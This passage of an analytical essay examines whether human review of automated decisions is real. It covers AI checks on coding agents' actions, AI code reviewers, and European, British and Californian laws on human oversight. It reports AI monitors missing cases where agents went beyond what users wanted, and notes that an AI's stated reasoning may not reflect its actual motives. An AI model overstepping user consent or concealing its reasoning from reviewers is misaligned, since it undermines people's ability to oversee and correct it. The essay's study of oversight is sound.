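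Users gave up some of this control themselves as they gained experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for trouble instead of approving each step, a move from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow or doing too much.

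Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who still received the requests approved 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI's AI reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from the company's staff. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they do seem to read requests that are rare and important enough.

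Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to its AI check.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI check stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

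The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the AI check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI check's rate stayed the same.

The table also suggests that people would add little as a second check. They stopped 15% of the commands that the AI caught but only 5% of those it missed. Adding a person would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. That difference is six commands, too few for a precise estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that human errors are independent of the AI's.

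The testers had less to lose than a developer at work, because the project wasn't theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that stops less often gets more done. It reports that teams that adopted AI approval completed about 25% more code changes, although the teams keen to adopt it may have been more productive anyway. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

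In an earlier Anthropic test, the AI check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Few people review every action carefully for long, but for someone who does, Anthropic wrote that switching to the AI check is "arguably a regression".

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced AI approval as an option in March. In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its version for Codex as a "reviewer swap" because it changes the reviewer but not the requests. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

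Human review of plans, which users often reject, could remain a useful check. A person can review one plan with some care and leave a second AI to check the hundred actions that follow. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would.

### Who reads the code?

Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which somebody has to accept before it takes effect. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% of 230 accepted changes written by AI agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer on record. The share with a human reviewer varied by agent, from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, though the samples for each agent are small. The person who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it, but that person wanted the change accepted.

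At OpenAI, an AI reviews every pull request. The company treats this review as one safeguard among several, on the grounds that nobody can assume AI-written code is correct.

Human reviewers still had to step in on 15.4% of the accepted pull requests in a study of AI agents' closed pull requests by Peralta and others, summarised by Vaughan (2026). Rejections are a poor measure of bad code, because only 35.7% of them were due to a real failure by the agent. Others were duplicates or broke a project's policies, and a third of all rejections had no visible reason.

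Whether less human review leads to more defects is less clear. Vaughan also describes a study of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, in which faster review with AI was not necessarily better. In another study he discusses, of 248,641 pull requests, AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own company's agent than on code from another company's. Vaughan suspects that the reviewers and agents from the same company share blind spots, but the reviewers may also have left fewer pointless comments.

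Meta's internal figures show that major incidents rose about as fast over a year as code changes that reached users, which would fit a constant number of failures per change. But Meta changed too many other things that year for anyone to tell how much its reviewers affected the result.

### Which of the reviewer's jobs are still in dispute?

An AI checker can take over much of the search for ordinary errors without getting tired, but other parts of a reviewer's job are harder to hand over.

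A second AI can't always tell whether a user has consented to an agent's action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the AI check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", an AI reviewer has to guess whether that includes deleting the copies that colleagues use, which the user could settle by answering a question.

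The AI that made or checked a decision is poorly suited to hearing an appeal against it. In the example with the shared blind spot, the checker can't see 5,000 of the 5,500 remaining errors. If the victims appeal to the same checker, it will reject nearly all of their appeals unless they bring new facts. An AI can write reasons for its decision, as OpenAI's reviewer does, but Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that an AI's stated reasoning does not always reflect what led to its action. A different AI would help somewhat. A person is more likely to make different mistakes from the checker, although the test with dangerous commands shows that this isn't guaranteed.

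Catalini and colleagues expect responsibility to remain human work, with experts paid to take responsibility for the AI's results much as insurers are paid to take on risk. An AI can't pay damages or lose a professional licence. But a company can pay damages without any employee having read the case, so responsibility alone doesn't require a human reviewer. People who want a named person to answer for each decision want more than compensation, and whether they should get it is a moral question that better AI won't settle.

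An AI could also help question the rules. It reviews far more cases than any moderator, so it could report that a ban on a slur mostly removes posts by the people the ban is meant to protect. But the firm has to ask for such reports, and somebody has to read them and be willing to change the rule, a step that was missing with Robodebt.

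## Do laws that require human review keep it real?

Several laws require people to take part in decisions that a firm could leave to software. A law can require that the person be present, be competent, or have authority to change the decision. It can also require results, such as a minimum share of errors caught. The main European and American laws require some mixture of presence, competence and authority, but none sets a minimum for errors caught.

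### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

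A firm can therefore put a person into the process before the decision or have one available afterwards. Article 22 doesn't describe that person. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators have added that a token review doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made the restriction harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision, because banks drew "strongly" on it and a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Had the court ruled otherwise,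 nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, since staff followed the score almost every time. That goes slightly further than the judgment, which relied on the German court's findings about the banks' habits and did not examine how their staff worked. How often staff follow a score is also an awkward legal test, because they should usually follow an accurate one, and a bank worried about failing the test could tell them to overrule the score occasionally, regardless of the merits.

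The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22, so that a firm could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the member states and Parliament agree.

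### Newer laws in Europe and California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

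In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) describes Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. He doubts regulators can check this. They can see that a firm assigned and trained somebody, but that reveals little about whether the person would notice a mistake. A legal duty to help people stay alert won't necessarily work. In a study he cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

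Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works, because the EU has postponed it. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amendment (dated 29 June 2026 in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, much of the checking that firms are automating now will fall outside Article 14, because neither ordinary content moderation nor financial fraud detection is on the high-risk list.

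The Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. Supervision is a weak requirement, because one person can supervise software that handles thousands of complaints. But platforms must also publish figures on errors and reversals, and the largest must pay for an independent audit every year. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users explain a complaint or add evidence to it. Without an explanation or new evidence, the complaint gives a qualified reviewer no information that the software didn't already have.

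In Britain, human involvement in most significant decisions can now come after the decision instead of before it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A firm can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people, hears their objections and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

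The new rules in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. One advantage is that a firm no longer needs a nominal reviewer to make automation lawful, but the rules mainly protect people who complain, and few do.

California has taken a narrower approach with health insurers. Since January 2025, software may not refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional with the right expertise may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Software can still approve care alone, so the law requires a person only where a mistake would save the insurer money. This also keeps the number of reviews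 down. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans like the one in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules for automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A business that automates such a decision must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request, and in most cases let them opt out or appeal to a person. These duties don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

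| Rule | When a person takes part | Competence | Authority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | In guidance | In guidance | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | Required | Required | None for the overseer |
| Digital Services Act | After a complaint | Required | Implied by the duty to reverse wrong decisions | Published, with no minimum |
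| UK rules since 2026 | On request afterwards | In guidance | In guidance | None |
| California, health insurers | Before a refusal | Required | Required | Periodic review of the software |
| California, automated decisions | Optional, but removes other duties | Required | Required | None |

### The cheapest way to comply

In the earlier example, the AI errs on 1% of cases, each error costs the firm $300 and other people $700, and an attentive reviewer catches 60% of errors for $3 a case. The firm could also use a nominal reviewer who signs everything for five cents a case, as at Cigna.

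| | Firm's cost per case | Other people's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | $3.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 |
| Nominal review | $3.05 | $7.00 | $10.05 |
| Attentive review | $4.20 | $2.80 | $7.00 |

Without a law, the firm has no human check. If a law requires only that a person approve each case, the firm chooses nominal review, and society pays five cents a case without any benefit. Attentive review would cost the firm another $1.15 a case, or $1.15 million a year on a million cases. If a regulator has a one-in-20 chance each year of discovering that the review is nominal, the fine has to exceed $23 million for the firm to prefer attentive review. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large enough fine is possible for many firms, but regulators seldom impose the maximum.

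A nominal reviewer can also save the firm more than the cost of careful review. Under the GDPR, the British rules and California's privacy rules, most duties on automated decisions do not apply when a human is really involved. If nobody discovers that the reviewer is nominal, the firm avoids having to offer an appeal to a person, and the applicant has fewer rights than if the firm had admitted that software made the decision.

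Firms appear to describe their systems with this in mind. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead. In finance, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Many of the people in these processes may do useful work, but the figures don't separate them from people who only sign off on the system's output.

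In a survey of AI adopters that the ICO cites, 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But when the ICO looked into recruitment at more than 30 employers, it found that they often relied on the tools alone without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since recruitment may be worse than other uses, but the difference is still a reason to distrust firms' claims that somebody checks the outputs.

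### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human review can do more harm than having no requirement. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that, according to research, people do badly, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. His more original claim is that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The promise gives the public a false sense of security, and the agency never has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use.

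Eric Loomis objected when a Wisconsin judge, in sentencing him, considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. The company kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's highest court allowed judges to use such scores if the score did not determine the sentence and the judges received written warnings about its limits. The court accepted a secret formula because judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could tell when the score was wrong.

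Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Spatola makes a similar complaint about newer American state laws, including some in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that rely partly on human review. He writes that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment" and that a check can become "procedural theater".

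The objection is strongest where the reviewer's job is to improve accuracy. Having a person hear an appeal or give reasons can be worthwhile even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. Green's alternative depends on agencies producing honest evidence about their own systems. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice against its method, so if they had been required to submit a justification, it might have been misleading. Public review would still have given outsiders an earlier chance to object.

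### Who takes the blame?

M.C. Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), partly from the 2009 crash of an Air France flight over the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

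The same thing happened after the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, although it had removed safeguards that might have prevented the crash. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, received three years' probation. She deserved blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

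This gives a firm a reason to want a nominal reviewer even without a law. In the example, uncaught errors cost the firm $3 a case, so a five-cent signature pays for itself if it shifts 2% of that cost onto the person who signed. The signature probably has little effect on damages, because courts usually make employers pay for their employees' negligence, so it protects the firm's reputation and managers more than its finances.

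A person who signed off on a decision can still help its victims, because lawyers can question that person under oath about how long the review took, what was in the file and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. A promise that people will make the decisions can also become enforceable, and the remaining claims against UnitedHealth depend on such a promise.

Courts can also find that a review wasn't real. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud, and the drivers sued in the Netherlands. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that a team of Uber employees had reviewed the cases. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 and found the team's role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its reviewers were qualified to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. The ruling shows the value of making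 the firm prove that its review was real, since the drivers could not have known how the team handled their cases. But it came about two and a half years after they sued, a long time for someone who needs the account to earn a living.

Regulators can use simpler evidence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* explains that, for British employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. An inspector can test this by checking a firm's records of when the reviewer opened the file, how long it stayed open, and when the letter went out. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim would show that the review wasn't real. These records are less useful when a reviewer leaves each file open for five minutes while doing something else.

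### Other ways to protect the check

Lawmakers can change a firm's incentives without specifying who must sit in front of the screen.

| Instrument | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for outcomes | The firm pays for harm to others | Victims must find and prove the error |
| Insurance | Careful firms pay lower premiums | Insurers need data on errors |
| Published override and reversal rates | Bad figures cost the firm customers or invite inspectors | The firm can discourage appeals |
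| Tests with seeded errors | Inattention becomes visible | Realistic errors can be expensive |
| Minimum time or staffing | Rushing no longer saves money | Time spent is not attention |
| Proof before removal | The firm must measure misses before it can save | Useful automation arrives later |

Liability lets a firm choose the cheapest way to prevent errors, whether that is a person, a second AI or a better form. Europe has been slow to use it. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes some defects easier to prove. It lets people claim for injuries or property damage caused by a faulty product, but not for purely financial losses, such as those from a bank wrongly refusing a loan.

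A firm can also accept liability voluntarily, by contract. Bauer argues that a large enough pledge to pay for failures could show customers which firms still have skilled people, because those firms expect to pay out less often. The pledge has to allow for failures that the customer can't prove:

pledge needed = customer's loss / chance of proving the failure

A customer who loses $10,000 and can prove half of all failures needs a pledge of $20,000. In Bauer's model, American contract law enforces only the actual loss, so the pledge works there only if customers can prove every failure. English law can allow a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as such an interest. Where the law blocks larger pledges, firms would do better to keep logs that make failures easier to prove. These results come from a model with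 rough numbers, and no one has tested such contracts in practice.

Insurers could reward careful firms with lower premiums, but some have instead excluded generative AI from liability coverage. Bauer notes that these exclusions appeared in January 2026. For a solvent firm, an exclusion strengthens the reason to check, because the firm bears the loss itself. It has much less effect on a small firm that one large claim would bankrupt, because that firm can't lose more than it owns.

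Requiring firms to publish figures on their decisions costs little, and governments have tried this measure most, but its value depends on how detailed the figures are. Under a US federal rule, Medicare Advantage and some other insurers had to start publishing their approval and refusal rates for prior authorization requests in 2026, but only as totals across all services. Such totals would have hidden the rise in nursing-facility refusals at UnitedHealthcare. Reversal rates are also hard to interpret, because a firm can lower its rate either by correcting its mistakes or by making appeals so tedious that people give up. Publishing the number of appeals and the time they take would make it easier to detect firms that discourage appeals.

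Regulators could test human review directly by planting errors without warning. US officials have done this at airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The government replaced the acting head of the screening agency and retrained staff, but in a similar exercise in 2017, investigators reportedly still got past screeners most of the time. The tests exposed a failure that ordinary records could not, though that was not enough to fix it. For benefits or insurance, an inspector could submit invented claims that contain a clear contradiction and see whether reviewers notice.

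Cervical cancer screening is the best example of a limit on speed. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed American laboratories that paid staff by the slide and let them rush, and Congress passed a law the next year. Under the federal rules, one person may examine no more than 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes each. A supervisor must re-check at least 10% of the slides that each person passes as normal, including some from women at higher risk. Staff also take a yearly test with slides whose diagnosis is known.

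When machines began to pick out the parts of a slide for a person to check, regulators let slides count as half if the person examined only those parts, which raised the limit to 200 a day. This is a practical way to split the gains from automation between speed and care, though the right fraction is uncertain and some specialists have recommended much lower daily totals. It is hard to tell how many cancers were caught because of the rules, since screening methods improved over the same period. A similar limit for claims reviewers would have made Cigna's batches of 50 refusals in ten seconds clearly illegal.

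Laws improve incentives most when they require a firm to prove that it can safely remove a human check before doing so. A firm that wants to save money on reviewers then has to measure how many errors they catch, which it otherwise has an incentive to ignore. Breast screening and aviation already work roughly this way. But suppliers replace AI models every few months, so a trial can be out of date before it ends. Regulators would have to accept smaller tests, repeated after each major change, and let firms that pass them reduce human review.

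Gathering proof takes time, and the delay can also lead to deaths. In the Swedish breast screening trial, reading scans with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. In a programme that screens a million women a year, each year of delay would postpone about 1,400 diagnoses, although some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

Permanent human review can become wasteful as AI improves. If the AI's error rate in the example falls to 0.1%, attentive review prevents only 60 cents of harm per case but still costs $3. A law that requires it for a million cases a year then wastes $2.4 million a year, before counting correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. People also wait longer for a loan or a benefit. A law could instead require human review only until independent tests show that the AI's error rate is low enough (below 0.5% in this example), and restore the requirement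 if the rate rises again. The firm would need to keep some reviewers' skills up to date so that review could resume.
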